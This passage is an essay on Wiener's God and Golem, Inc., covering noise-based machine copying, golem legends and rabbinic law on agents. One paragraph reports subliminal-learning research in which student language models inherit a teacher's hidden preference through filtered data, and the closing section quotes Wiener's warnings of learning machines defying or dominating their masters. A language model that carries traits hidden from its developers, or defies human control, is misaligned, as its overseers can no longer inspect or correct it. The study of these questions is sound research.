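If the set of white boxes is incomplete, the copy will be wrong. Suppose the black box cubes its input and the experimenter has only the two white boxes of the example. The averages are 3 and 0, so the copy outputs 3x. Wiener noted that a truncated sum still has the smallest average squared error possible with those white boxes. But for an input of 4, the original gives 64 and the copy gives 12. Gaussian noise rarely reaches 4, so such errors add little to the average, and a copy that fits well on noise can fail badly on an unusual input.

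The averages are defined over every noise signal that the generator might have produced, so measuring them directly would mean repeating the test many times with fresh noise and reading the outputs at the same moment in each run. In practice one long run is enough. The statistics of the noise do not change with time, and what the generator does now is independent of what it does later, so different stretches of one run can replace separate runs, just as one die thrown 6,000 times gives about the same average as 6,000 dice thrown once. Mathematicians call this the ergodic property, and a theorem guarantees that the average over time agrees with the average over all possible noise signals with probability 1. A capacitor can take the average over time, because its voltage depends on the total charge that has flowed into it.

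Most machines also respond to past inputs. In chapter IX of the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener dealt with this by using white boxes whose outputs are products of "Hermite polynomials in the Laguerre coefficients of the past of the input". A Laguerre coefficient is a weighted total of everything received so far,

cₙ(t) = ∫₀^∞ x(t − τ) ψₙ(τ) dτ,

where τ is how long ago an input arrived and ψₙ is a weight that fades as τ grows. The first two weights are e^(−τ/2) and (1 − τ)e^(−τ/2). A few such numbers summarise the recent past, much as a few musical notes summarise a chord. When the input is white noise they are independent Gaussian quantities, so each can play the part that x played in the example. With suitable scaling, the white boxes put out c₀, c₁, c₀c₁, (c₀² − 1)/√2 and so on.

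The number of white boxes grows quickly. Ten Laguerre coefficients, with products up to the third degree, require 285, plus a constant. The boxes need many electronic multipliers, which were expensive and hard to make accurate. Wiener was eager for details of a multiplier by the engineer Dennis Gabor that worked up to about 1,000 cycles per second. He argued that expense is a less fundamental consideration than possibility, which is fair when the aim is to show that such a machine can exist.

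Wiener overstated what the method can copy, however. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that the white boxes can approximate "any machine whatever", but in *Cybernetics* he had admitted that his class of machines, though very general, does not include all of them. A machine in this class must respond to the same input in the same way whenever it arrives, and in Liu's reconstruction it must also have a limited memory. The method therefore does not cover the book's learning machines. Samuel's checkers program, for example, does not qualify while it is learning, because something it learned long ago can still affect its play.

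### Is this reproduction?

In the procedure so far, a person reads the averages and sets the white boxes. Wiener pointed out that the apparatus could easily do this itself by turning the averages directly into settings of potentiometers, adjustable resistors like the volume control on a radio. The black box would then impose its pattern of action on a machine that could have taken on any pattern. He compared this to a gene in a nutrient medium, which causes loose molecules to form another gene like itself. In *Cybernetics* he called the two processes "philosophically very similar".

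Wiener reports that when he presented his account of machine reproduction to philosophers and biochemists, they called it entirely different from biological reproduction. They said that a machine's parts are iron and brass, whose fine chemical structure has nothing to do with their function, whereas living matter is living down to its molecules. Biochemists also knew that living matter copies itself when the two strands of DNA separate and each gathers the pieces it needs to rebuild the double spiral.

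Wiener conceded that the details differ. He answered that fine structure does matter in solid-state electronics, and that living things are probably not alive below the level of the molecule either. He also argued that the template account was incomplete, because something must carry the communication between a gene and the loose pieces around it. He guessed that this was some kind of radiation, but biologists have since explained the copying by the chemical fit between the pieces and by the enzymes that join them. His argument did not depend on that guess, because he had never made the claim his critics refuted, that machines and genes copy themselves by the same mechanism.

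A more damaging objection is that a suitable blank machine must already exist. Somebody has to build the white boxes, the noise generator, the multipliers and the potentiometers, while the black box only responds to noise. In *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the early history of self-reproducing machines, Taylor and Dorin find Wiener's example not entirely satisfactory because the copied behaviour plays no active part in the copying.

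Wiener could reply that nothing reproduces without help from its surroundings. A virus, which he used as an example, depends on the cell it infects. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby took this idea to an extreme in 1962. According to Taylor and Dorin, he called the yawn a self-reproducing system because it reproduces itself in an environment of people. But "reproduction" means little if the environment is allowed to do all the copying. Bacteria make more bacteria out of sugar and salts, which are far simpler than they are, while Wiener's machine can be copied only as long as there are blanks, which are at least as complicated as the machine they turn into.

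In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann (1951) imagined a machine that avoids this objection. It sits in a reservoir among many floating elementary parts of about a dozen kinds. The machine has a constructor A, which builds any machine from a description; a copier B, which duplicates any description; and a controller C. Together these form D, which is given a description of itself, I_D. The controller has A build a new D from I_D, and then has B copy I_D. It puts the copy into the new D and releases the result, which is a duplicate of the original.

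Von Neumann's design uses I_D in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. I_D therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Cells use DNA in much the same way, although von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew DNA's structure.

Von Neumann also warned against choosing parts that are too large and capable, because then "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it", as Taylor and Dorin quote him from 1949. Wiener's blank comes close to being such a part. Still, von Neumann's machine was not a working device either. He left out fuel and repair, and the only detailed design he completed was for a version that took up about 200,000 squares on a grid. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

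Wiener knew of this work and thought it answered a different question. He credited von Neumann with showing that a machine can be complicated enough to reproduce itself, and said that he himself was giving a practical procedure for a particular class of machines. One advantage of Wiener's procedure is that it can copy a machine nobody understands, because it doesn't need a description of the original as von Neumann's constructor does.

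Developers today often train one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that nobody meant to pass on, an effect they named subliminal learning. In the example described in Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a teacher that favours a certain animal writes sequences of numbers, the researchers filter out any mention of the animal, and a student trained on the numbers comes to favour it too. As with Wiener's noise test, responses that seem unrelated to a trait can carry it into a copy without anyone describing it or knowing it is there. But Wiener's blank can take on the behaviour of a machine built to a quite different plan, whereas Cloud and colleagues explained their effect by the student and teacher starting from the same initial weights. Tang and colleagues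 found that sharing initial weights makes a great difference but is not strictly necessary. In their tests on Pythia, a family of small models, the student ended up favouring the animal more than any of the control students in 97% of runs when it started as the same model as the teacher, and in only 19% when the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed. In those successful runs, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points for identical models and 0.8 when both weights and data order differed. A student model is much less of a blank than Wiener's white boxes, because what it picks up depends heavily on the model it started as.

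### Copying errors and evolution

Wiener wanted his machines to have heredity in Darwin's sense, which requires variation as well as copying, and he found the variation in copying errors. In the worked example, the experimenter has to stop averaging at some point. After 10,000 independent readings, the average that should be 2 will typically be off by about 0.1, and the one that should be 4.24 by about 0.17. The copy might come out as 2.1x + 2.9(x² − 1). If this copy then serves as the black box for another blank, the new averages will scatter around 2.1 and 4.1. Nothing corrects them towards the original values, so each generation inherits the earlier errors and adds its own. The first copy may have a completely different structure from the original black box, but the next is a white box copied from a white box, so it has the same structure as its parent as well as nearly the same behaviour.

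Wiener said that natural selection rests on heredity, variation and differences in survival. His apparatus has the first two but not the third, because a bad copy lasts as long as a good one unless someone scraps it. The variation is also narrow, since errors can change only the settings of the white boxes and cannot add a white box that the blank lacks.

Von Neumann's scheme allows more variation between parent and offspring. A change in I_D usually ruins the machine, but he showed that the description can also cover an additional device F, which plays no part in reproduction. If the description of F changes, the resulting machine can still reproduce, but it also builds something different. Such changes can make the offspring more complicated than the parent.

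Even heredity, variation and selection together may not produce anything complex. Taylor and Dorin describe early experiments in which Nils Barricelli had numbers copy themselves along a strip of squares and mutate when two of them collided. The numbers adapted to their surroundings, but Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He got further when he changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another. Wiener showed that machines could have a kind of genetics, but his method gives little reason to expect that they would evolve very far.

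### Creator and creature

Wiener thought that people deny machines the power to reproduce because they want to exalt God above man and man above matter. The denial supports sharp lines between living and non-living things and between creator and creature. He placed God's creation of man, the begetting of living things and the reproduction of machines in "the same order of phenomena".

His method does blur the line between creator and creature in one way. A white box that began as a copy can serve as the original for the next copy, so whether it counts as image or archetype depends on its place in the series. But parents had always been creatures who made others in their own image. Wiener's new claim was that something non-living could also be both creature and creator, so his argument does more to weaken the line between living and non-living things. Even so, his method depends on a supply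 of blanks that people have built.

The comparison with God is looser still, and Wiener had warned that it was incomplete. No orthodox Jew or Christian believes that man could take God's place and do whatever God does, as he could if he were God's operative image in Wiener's sense. When theologians say that man is made in God's image, they usually mean that he resembles God in some respect, such as reason or moral choice. God is also supposed to have created the world from nothing, whereas Wiener's engineer starts with a blank machine and a catalogue of parts.

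Unlike the God of the Bible, an engineer can also create something without understanding it. The black-box method lets an engineer produce any number of working copies of a machine without ever finding out how it works.

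## What is a golem, and what did 1960s writers make of it?

In Jewish tradition, a golem is a humanlike figure that a learned man forms from earth and brings to life with sacred letters or names. It obeys orders and usually cannot speak. The word goes back to Psalm 139, where it means something like an embryo or an unfinished body. Wiener put the golem in his title but barely used it, while two of his contemporaries, Gershom Scholem and Azriel Rosenfeld, made much more use of it. Rosenfeld drew on rabbinic law, which also has a rule about people who act through something that cannot refuse.

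### From Rava's man to the golem of Prague

The oldest story is only 23 words of Aramaic in the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and legend (Sanhedrin 65b). Rava, a Babylonian rabbi of the fourth century, created a man and sent him to his colleague Rabbi Zeira. Zeira spoke to the man, got no answer, and said, "You are from the sages. Return to your dust" (translation from Sefaria's *The Golem*). We never learn why Rava made the man or why Zeira destroyed him, and nobody in the story blames either of them. Rava had just said that the righteous could create a world if they wished, so the man seems to be an example of this power.

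In the next lines, two other rabbis study the *Sefer Yetzirah* ("Book of Creation") every Sabbath eve, and a calf comes into being, which they eat. The *Sefer Yetzirah* is an obscure ancient book in which God forms every soul by weighing, exchanging and combining the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Some medieval Jews in France and Germany read it as instructions, reasoning that someone who knew the right combinations might create with letters as God had. In a ritual that Sapir (2023) quotes, the maker walks forward reciting the letters, and the creature rises. To destroy it, he goes round backwards, reciting the letters in reverse order, and the creature sinks into the ground.

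These mystics sought a religious experience rather than a servant. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, such creation is purely contemplative in the legends at the end of Judah ben Barzillai's twelfth-century commentary. When the sages in these legends wanted to eat the calf they had created, they forgot everything they had learned. Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, thought the medieval ritual gave the mystic an ecstatic vision of God's creative power. The golem turned back to dust as soon as it was made, and its purpose was "purely psychic", in a phrase quoted in the Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*.

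The dangerous golem comes from the legend of Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, in Poland, who died in 1583. His descendant Tzvi Ashkenazi, known as the Hakham Tzvi, passed on the report that Elijah saw his creature grow "larger and stronger because of the Name". According to a June 2026 Public Discourse essay on the law of the golem, Elijah judged that it would soon be able to destroy the world, so he returned it to dust, and it scratched his face as it fell. The danger came from the golem's continued growth, not from rebellion or a misunderstood order, and Elijah had to stop it while he still could.

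Such stories are very rare in the older sources, Charles Rubin writes in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, published in The New Atlantis. He traces the runaway golem of popular culture to a version by one of the brothers Grimm, a 1921 play by H. Leivick and the 1920 film by Paul Wegener. According to Cathy Gelbin, Jakob Grimm published a version in 1808, and in 1812 another German writer, Achim von Arnim, wrote a novella in which a Polish rabbi makes a golem double of a woman called Isabella.

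Judah Loew of Prague (died 1609), whom Jews call the Maharal, was a real and famous rabbi, but the story that he made a golem arose long after his death. Leiman's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* answers ten "proofs" of the story that a rabbinic journal had printed. One was a phrase on Loew's tombstone, "it is not possible to relate", but the full line means that nobody could relate the whole effect of his good deeds. Leiman found no mention of the golem in Loew's many writings, in those of his contemporaries, or in any Hebrew book from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. A 1745 biography of Loew doesn't mention one either.

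Some of these writers had a reason to raise the subject, so their silence is stronger evidence than that of writers who had none. In 1615 Zalman Zvi Aufhausen defended the Jews against a charge of making golems from clay. He answered that no one had been able to do so since Talmudic times, and that in German lands "our Golems" were born from their mothers. In 1780 a rabbi born in Prague listed famous golems, including the one from Chelm, but left out Loew's. A few years later Saul Berlin recalled a miracle in which Loew brought the Prague castle down from heaven, but gave a different rabbi's golem as an example.

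The earliest clear evidence that Leiman cites for Loew's golem dates from 1836. He suggests that storytellers may have taken the story from Avigdor Kara, an earlier Prague rabbi, just as they had credited Loew with another man's castle miracle. In these early tales, according to NEH's *Golem Revival*, Loew made the golem for his own use, to fetch water and chop wood.

Rabbi Yudl Rosenberg gave the golem a new role in 1909, when he published a book in which Loew's golem protects the Jews of Prague from the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes. He claimed the book came from an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law, but he had forged the manuscript. Jewish Action's *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* lists mistakes that a contemporary of Loew would not have made. For example, the book has Rudolf II ruling in 1573, when Maximilian II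 was still emperor, and includes a cardinal who never served in Prague. The link between Loew and the golem was already in print before Rosenberg was born. Leiman also found no evidence that the real Loew ever stopped a blood libel.

### How little Wiener used it

Wiener mentions the golem only at the start of Part V and in the closing explanation of his title. In Part V he imagines a scholar two centuries earlier who claims to make machines that learn games or reproduce. Wiener says the Inquisition would have condemned him unless he could convince some great patron that he could turn base metals into gold, as Loew, who claimed to have brought the clay golem to life, "had persuaded the Emperor Rudolf". Wiener adds that an inventor in his own day could cast black spells "from now till doomsday" in perfect safety if he convinced a computer company that his magic was useful to it.

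Loew appears here as a magician with a powerful patron. Wiener never explains the "Inc." in his title, but this passage probably does, since the company has taken the emperor's place as patron. A contemporary account records that Loew had a private audience with Rudolf in 1592, but the golem entered Loew's legend more than two centuries later. Wiener treated the popular version as history, or at least did not separate the two.

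In Part VIII, Wiener calls the machine the golem's modern counterpart and says he has already made this comparison, though Part V only implies it. He leaves out most of what makes the legend distinctive: the letters that animate the golem, its inability to speak, its growth, the injury to its maker, and the way its maker can undo it. He also leaves out the rabbis' debate about whether a golem counts as a person.

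The comparison with golems is loose even for the subjects Wiener cared about most, because golems in these stories neither learn nor reproduce. They were useful to him because a man who forms a golem from dust imitates God, who formed Adam from dust. In one Talmudic passage, Adam is himself a golem before he receives a soul. The parallel gave Wiener a single image of creators and creatures for his title.

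Wiener took his warnings from other tales, including *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* and "The Monkey's Paw". Rubin calls the golem's part in the book "minuscule" and notes that Wiener did not draw on Jewish tradition for his examples of danger. One likely reason is that the golem of Chelm goes wrong by growing, while Wiener was more worried about machines that do exactly what people ask. Yet he had a suitable Jewish example available in the golem of Rosenberg's book, which Rubin describes as reasonable "in a literal-minded way". Wiener used almost the same words for the magic in the tales he chose.

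### Scholem's Golem of Rehovot

Gershom Scholem compared the golem with a computer point by point. In the 1960s the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, replaced its first computer, WEIZAC, which had begun to fail after about four years. When Scholem heard that the new machine was ready, he suggested the name Golem Aleph, after the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet, to Chaim Pekeris, who had led the WEIZAC project. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* summarises the address Scholem gave on 17 June 1965.

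Scholem first compared the 22 letters whose combinations brought Loew's golem to life with the computer's two digits, zero and one. He thought the old Kabbalists, the Jewish mystics, would have welcomed "this simplification of their own system". This is his best comparison, because in both cases symbols make lifeless material act, and rearranging them changes what it does. He also compared the name of God, which drove the golem, with the electricity that drove the computer. That comparison is weaker because almost any machine has some source of power.

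Scholem admitted that the computer did not look human and joked that its beauty must be on the inside. In the version of the legend he told, Loew forgot one Friday to put the golem to rest for the Sabbath, and it swelled and went on a rampage until Loew tore the holy name from its mouth. Scholem expected computers to shrink instead as engineers improved them. He was right about their size, but they became far more powerful as they shrank, and the golem of Chelm had likewise grown stronger as it grew larger.

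Scholem doubted that the Prague golem could correct its mistakes. The new one seemed able "to learn and to improve himself", and Scholem congratulated the modern Kabbalists on having done better than the ancient ones. Learning also separates Wiener's machines from the golem of legend, but Wiener saw it as a reason for caution too.

Scholem ended by complaining that the institute had never funded his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic, and had preferred applied mathematics with its "sinister possibilities". He then made a plea to both the golem and its creator, Pekeris: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". Wiener's critic Samuel would have disliked the confusion of addressing the machine as well as its maker. The speech was largely a joke, and Scholem offered no theory of how a computer might destroy the world.

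### Could a golem count as a person?

In *Religion and the Robot* (1966), Azriel Rosenfeld asked whether Jewish law could ever treat a machine as human. He was an ordained rabbi and a research professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. He used "robot" to mean a computer that could pass the mathematician Alan Turing's test. An interrogator talks with the computer by teletype, and it passes if he cannot tell it from a person, however long and cleverly he tries. Rosenfeld expected such a machine to demand the vote, claim an immortal soul, and perhaps ask to convert to Judaism.

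He considered three tests of being human: human parents, human form and intelligence. To find out which matter in law, he looked for rulings on cases that met one test but not another.

| Case | Human parent | Human form | Intelligence | Legally human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child born with a severely deformed face | Yes | In doubt | Not at issue | Yes |
| Person whom the rabbis judged to lack understanding | Yes | Yes | In doubt | Yes |
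| Human-shaped offspring of an animal | No | Yes | Not considered | No |
| Rava's golem | No | Yes | No | No |
| Machine that passes Turing's test | No | Possibly | Yes | Rosenfeld's question |

The early rabbinic ruling that "anything lacking human form is not a child" was about whether the mother was ritually unclean, not about who counts as human. Rabbi Eleazar Fleckeles of Prague (1754–1826) explained this when someone suggested letting a deformed baby die, and he ruled that causing its death would be murder. In the seventeenth century, Rabbi Jacob Hagiz had doubted whether it was culpable to kill a person who had no hearing, speech or understanding, but later authorities rejected his doubt. A human parent is therefore enough to make someone human in Jewish law, but Rosenfeld still had to ask whether one is necessary.

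The golem was his best precedent. The Hakham Tzvi asked whether a golem could count towards a minyan, the ten men required for communal prayer. He answered no, because Zeira destroyed Rava's golem and would not have done so if that were murder. He added that even if a golem were human, its killer might escape the death penalty, because the biblical verse on murder can be read as referring to "a man within a man", which he took to mean someone who grew inside a mother.

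His son, Jacob Emden, gave the further reason that Rava's golem had no intelligence. Emden compared its errand to the errands people train dogs to run, and called it "no more than an animal in human shape". Rosenfeld noted that none of the authorities he consulted rejected the golem simply because it had no human parents, although they were looking for extra reasons. Nearly all mentioned its lack of intelligence. He concluded that an intelligent golem, which could have answered Zeira, "might well have been regarded as human".

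This is mostly an argument from silence, and it is weak because a judge who already has a good reason need not list others, and these rabbis were discussing a golem that could not speak. Rosenfeld had better evidence in the Hakham Tzvi's assumption that if Rava's golem were human at all, it might even be Jewish, because Rava had made it and it was therefore like his child. That at least allows that making someone could substitute for being his parent.

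Other commentators thought nobody could make an intelligent golem. One, the Maharsha, wrote that Rava could not create speech, which is the power of the soul. Another wrote only that Rava had received no help from above to give his golem speech, which leaves open whether someone else might. Rosenfeld advised waiting to see what artificial intelligence research would achieve.

Machines now answer when spoken to, so Zeira's question no longer distinguishes them from people as easily. Public Discourse replies that language models speak only superficially, because no Creator gave them a soul. This position is consistent, since speech might be necessary for a soul but not sufficient. But it rests on a belief about where souls come from, which the golem rulings cannot settle. Rosenfeld had proposed that intelligence might be the visible sign of a soul, partly because an old Aramaic translation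 of Genesis calls the living Adam "a speaking spirit".

The essay also attributes to the Hakham Tzvi the broad principle that whatever cannot bear obligations is not a person, but in Rosenfeld's account he argued from Zeira's act instead. Emden's words count against the principle, because they imply that someone can be a person without having duties. He said that children and people without understanding are exempt from the commandments and do not count for a minyan, but that anyone who kills them is culpable.

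Rosenfeld did not think it was wrong to try to make such machines. He quoted a rabbi who called Rava's act "entirely permissible", and rejected the comparison with the Tower of Babel, whose builders tried to rival God. He did suspect people behind the Iron Curtain, where computer science went by the American name "cybernetics", of wanting to rival God. Wiener agreed that making automata was a legitimate use of human curiosity, but he objected to sorcery, by which he meant using great powers for base purposes.

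### Who answers for an agent that cannot refuse?

If a golem is not a person, someone else has to answer for what it does. The rulings on golems that Rosenfeld discusses cover prayer and killing but not damage golems might cause, so the Talmud's rules on agents are more useful here. Rabbi Daniel Nevins applied those rules to machines in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), and the law committee of the Conservative movement in American Judaism approved his opinion by 18 votes to none.

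A person's agent normally counts in law as the person himself. The rabbis derived this rule from the Passover lamb, which the Bible tells the whole community to slaughter although one person does it. The rule does not cover wrongdoing. If Reuben sends Simon to steal an ox and Simon does it, Simon is liable and cannot plead that he followed orders. God had ordered him not to steal, and the rabbis of the Talmud reasoned that when a master and his student give conflicting orders, one should obey the master. Reuben is still morally at fault for leading Simon into wrongdoing.

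That exception creates a difficulty when the agent is a thing. Under Jewish law, a person can acquire an ownerless object when it lands in his courtyard, so in Bava Metzia 10b the rabbis considered whether a courtyard acts as its owner's agent. Suppose the courtyard "acquires" something that belongs to someone else. If the exception applied, the courtyard's owner would escape liability because his agent did the wrong, and since a courtyard cannot be punished, nobody would be liable for the theft.

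Two rabbis avoided this result with different tests. Ravina said the exception applies only if the agent is itself under an obligation. A courtyard has no duty not to steal, so the person using it is liable. Rav Sama said the exception applies only if the agent could have chosen not to act. A courtyard has no choice about what people put in it, so the person using it is again liable.

The Talmud tests Ravina's view with the case of a man who tells his wife or slave to steal. Neither could pay the fine at the time, because neither controlled any property. But both have a duty not to steal, and they become liable to pay once the wife is divorced or the slave freed. An agent's lack of money therefore does not shift liability to the sender. Nevins acknowledges that the comparison reflects a society that gave wives and slaves few rights.

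A related early commentary applies the same idea to grazing. A man whose sheep graze in someone else's field is liable if he handed them to a child or to someone without understanding, but not if he handed them to a capable son or servant.

None of these texts mentions machines. Nevins applied them to machines himself, and argued that current machines fail both tests because they have no obligations and cannot refuse an order that falls within their operating limits. He thought it as absurd to whip a driverless car for killing a pedestrian as to punish a courtyard for stealing a goat, so liability stays with a person.

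Chatbots now refuse some requests, which can look like a choice and makes Rav Sama's test harder to apply. His test concerns an agent who acts if he wants to and need not act if he doesn't. A machine that refuses because of its training meets that test only if the training has given it something like a will. The refusal alone doesn't show this, since a courtyard with a locked gate also keeps things out, and nobody would say that it wants to. Ravina's test is easier to apply, because the ability to refuse does not create a duty. Nevins left open whether a future machine with real moral judgement might be responsible for its own actions.

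An essay in Public Discourse reaches a similar conclusion from the Talmud's law of fire. Someone whose fire spreads to a neighbour's field has to pay for the damage, as if he had shot an arrow into it. If he gives the fire to a competent adult who could have refused, that adult's choice ends his liability. The essay likens a weapon that selects its own target to the fire and holds the commander who deploys it responsible, much as a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot. It goes further and holds the sender responsible for everything an automaton does, whether or not he intended it.

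As Nevins describes it, the older law is less absolute. An owner owes less when his animal does something unexpected than when it behaves as such animals usually do. The rabbis also disagreed about harm caused through a chain of events, as when a thrown stone knocks another loose. In 2018, two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, used a medieval distinction to argue that a driverless car might limit its user's responsibility. Under that distinction, a man who ploughs with an ox on the Sabbath is fully liable for the work because the yoked ox is like a tool in his hands, but a man who loads a donkey is not fully liable because the donkey walks of its own accord. They suggested that a car that chooses its own route is more like the donkey.

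That distinction comes from the law of Sabbath work, so it does not by itself determine who pays for an injury. But it shows that a rabbinic court would have more to consider than whether someone had set the machine going.

Even where the rule applies, it does not determine who should be held liable. Rava and Elijah each made and used their own golem, but engineers design a driverless car, a company may run it, and a passenger only tells it where to go. Nevins first assigned liability to whoever was most responsible for the particular action, then asked whether it was reasonable to blame passengers who could not understand or control how the car drove. He thought makers and users might have to share liability. Ravina and Rav Sama never had to divide liability this way, because nobody had designed the courtyard to make decisions for its owner.

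## What did Wiener mean by sorcery and gadget worship?

Wiener used "sorcery" to mean the use of great powers for base purposes. His modern examples were using automation for personal profit or to start a nuclear war. He called engineers and organisers "gadget worshipers" if they preferred machines to people because machines lack human limits and never object. He develops both ideas in Part V, starting from a religious offence that most of his readers would have regarded as an old superstition.

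### The Black Mass and Simon Magus

The Catholic Church teaches that a priest turns bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ during Mass. The Black Mass is a blasphemous version of this ceremony. Wiener thought an unbeliever would find the Black Mass silly and obscene, and that a person has to reason like a believer to see what is wrong with it.

Like the Church, the sorcerer believes that the priest performs a real miracle, that the consecrated bread (the Host) can then work further miracles, and that only an ordained priest can consecrate it. Both also believe that a priest whom the Church has expelled keeps this power, though he risks damnation by using it. Wiener says it is natural for someone who believes all this to think of getting hold of the Host and using it for himself. He considers this, rather than the orgies, the central sin of the Black Mass. The Host's magic is good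 in itself, and the sin is to use it for anything but the glory of God.

His other example is Simon Magus, a magician in the Acts of the Apostles who offered the apostles money for the power to pass on the Holy Spirit, which Peter refused. Simony, the buying and selling of church offices and their powers, is named after him. Wiener imagines that Simon was puzzled and hurt because he thought his offer was fair, and compares him to a captain of industry who makes an inventor a flattering offer for an invention and is turned down. Wiener recalls that Dante put simonists in Hell, then remarks that simony is of course extinct in the rational modern world. He repeats "It is extinct" three times, the last time with a question mark.

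Wiener treats sorcery and simony as one sin, but the sorcerer misuses a power he already has, while Simon tries to buy one, and Peter would have sinned too by selling it. In automation, sorcery is mainly the fault of the deployer, who puts a machine to a bad use. Simony is also a temptation for the maker, who has something to sell. Wiener had been in Peter's position in 1947, when he refused to share his research with a missile builder.

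### Which uses are base?

Wiener meant his definition of sorcery to apply whether or not people believe in God, as long as they still have any sense of right and wrong.

The comparison with the Host is weaker here. Believers hold that God gave the Host its power and decided what it is for, so any other use is a perversion, but nobody decided the purpose of a computer in this way. Wiener therefore needs another standard for which purposes are base, and he gives only examples. Few people would dispute that nuclear war is a base purpose. Profit is harder to judge, because almost every company that automated a factory in 1964 did so partly to make money, and calling that sorcery would make most of industry sorcery too.

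Wiener probably meant something narrower than his definition in *God and Golem, Inc.* In the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he described two large meetings with business managers. He was delighted that many of them wanted the new machines to give people more leisure and a richer life, rather than serve "merely for profits" and "the worship of the machine as a new brazen calf". The word "merely" suggests that he objected to profit as the only aim. On this reading, a manufacturer may earn money from a machine, but he becomes a sorcerer if he will sacrifice everything else to profit. This is a reconstruction, because the definition in *God and Golem, Inc.* lacks that qualification.

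Wiener did not count curiosity about automata as sorcery, because he thought that people stunt their intelligence when they set fixed limits on what they may ask. This fits his account of the Black Mass, in which the priest and the sorcerer know the same things, so the sorcerer's knowledge cannot be what makes him a sinner.

Wiener was less tolerant of haste. At the end of his 1960 article in *Science*, he accepted the scientist's creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he denied that this justifies using every new power as fast as possible. The distinction between studying and using is clear enough for a theorem but much less clear in engineering, where building a learning machine is both a way to study it and a step towards selling it. Wiener's refusal in 1947 suggests that he knew this, because he withheld research from the missile builder, not a weapon.

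### The master who wants no answer back

Wiener said he knew gadget worshipers best from his own world of free enterprise, but that they also existed under communism. Both systems have people who want power and are impatient with human limitations, especially with how undependable and unpredictable people are. You can recognise such a person, he wrote, by the subordinates he chooses. They are meek and wholly at his disposal. They work hard but show little initiative, and they are usually ineffective once they stop acting as limbs for his brain. He is delighted to learn that machines can take over some of their work, because a machine is fast and reliable, never talks back and needs no personal consideration.

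Wiener's even treatment of East and West was deliberate. In 1961 he published an article in the Moscow journal *Voprosy Filosofii* that criticised rigid social doctrines of any kind. He argued that Marx belonged to the first industrial revolution and Adam Smith to an earlier stage of it, while his own contemporaries were well into the second. The journal printed a longer Marxist rebuttal alongside the article. Wiener expected Americans would have reacted almost as strongly if he had published it in the United States first.

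The gadget worshiper has several motives, some worse than others. There is nothing wrong with admiring a machine's speed and accuracy. Taking pleasure in a servant who never objects is worse. If the master's plans are morally doubtful, Wiener wrote, this slave will never reprove him, "even to the extent of a questioning glance". The wish to put the responsibility for a terrible decision somewhere else is worse still, and serious enough that Wiener discusses it at length.

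When a wicked order needs a hundred clerks to carry it out, a hundred people have the chance to refuse, delay or tell somebody. If machines do the clerks' work, far fewer people have that chance. The master may see this as efficiency, but it also removes a check on him.

Wiener took his examples of the perfect servant from fiction. The Slave of the Lamp, the genie in the story of Aladdin, wants no day off or television set, and needs no room, because he appears from nowhere when someone rubs the lamp. Wiener also mentions *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about a factory that makes artificial workers, which gave English the word "robot". He uses the play only to illustrate the subordinate a master dreams of. He leaves out the plot, in which, as Vice recalls, the robots try to wipe out the human race. A revolt would have made a more dramatic warning, but it would have distracted from the dangers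 of a servant that obeys.

The portrait is a caricature, since Wiener names no actual gadget worshiper and describes no particular case. He admits that the wish to escape responsibility is hard to establish in any given instance. But the type is recognisable without his religious vocabulary. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* places Wiener among the critics of the wish to master nature, events, other people and uncertainty itself. That wish fits the gadget worshiper, who dislikes people mainly because they are unpredictable. The essay goes further than Wiener by treating the wish for mastery as a large part of what drives science and technology in general, whereas Wiener thought curiosity could be free of it.

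Wiener also rejected the opposite view, that any mechanical aid to thought is blasphemous and degrading. He said in Part VI that his position was as far from this view as from gadget worship. Jewish Philosophy Place's *Cybernetics (God and Golem)* (2012), a short reading of the book, presents it as both an attack on the taboo against comparing machines with living things and an argument against gadget worshipers.

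### Does a capable servant have to resist?

In his 1960 article, Wiener gave a reason why the gadget worshiper cannot have what he wants. He wrote that slavery is both cruel and self-contradictory, because the owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help him but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His example was a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman. He supposed that such slaves must often have dominated their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes. As machines grew more capable, he thought, people were coming closer to the catastrophe that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen, in which machines rule them.

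He had given a similar warning in *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay for *The New York Times*. According to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, the paper's Sunday editor, Lester Markel, asked him what the ultimate machine age was likely to be. Markel had him rewrite the draft, but the paper never printed the essay. Anders Fernstedt found it in MIT's archives in December 2012, and the *Times* reported on it in Markoff (2013), *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*.

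This is the source of Wiener's remark that every degree of independence we give a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance. In the passage that Vice reprints, he adds that the genie will not willingly go back in the bottle, and that we have no reason to expect genies to be "well disposed to us". He concludes that only a humanity "capable of awe" can control its new powers.

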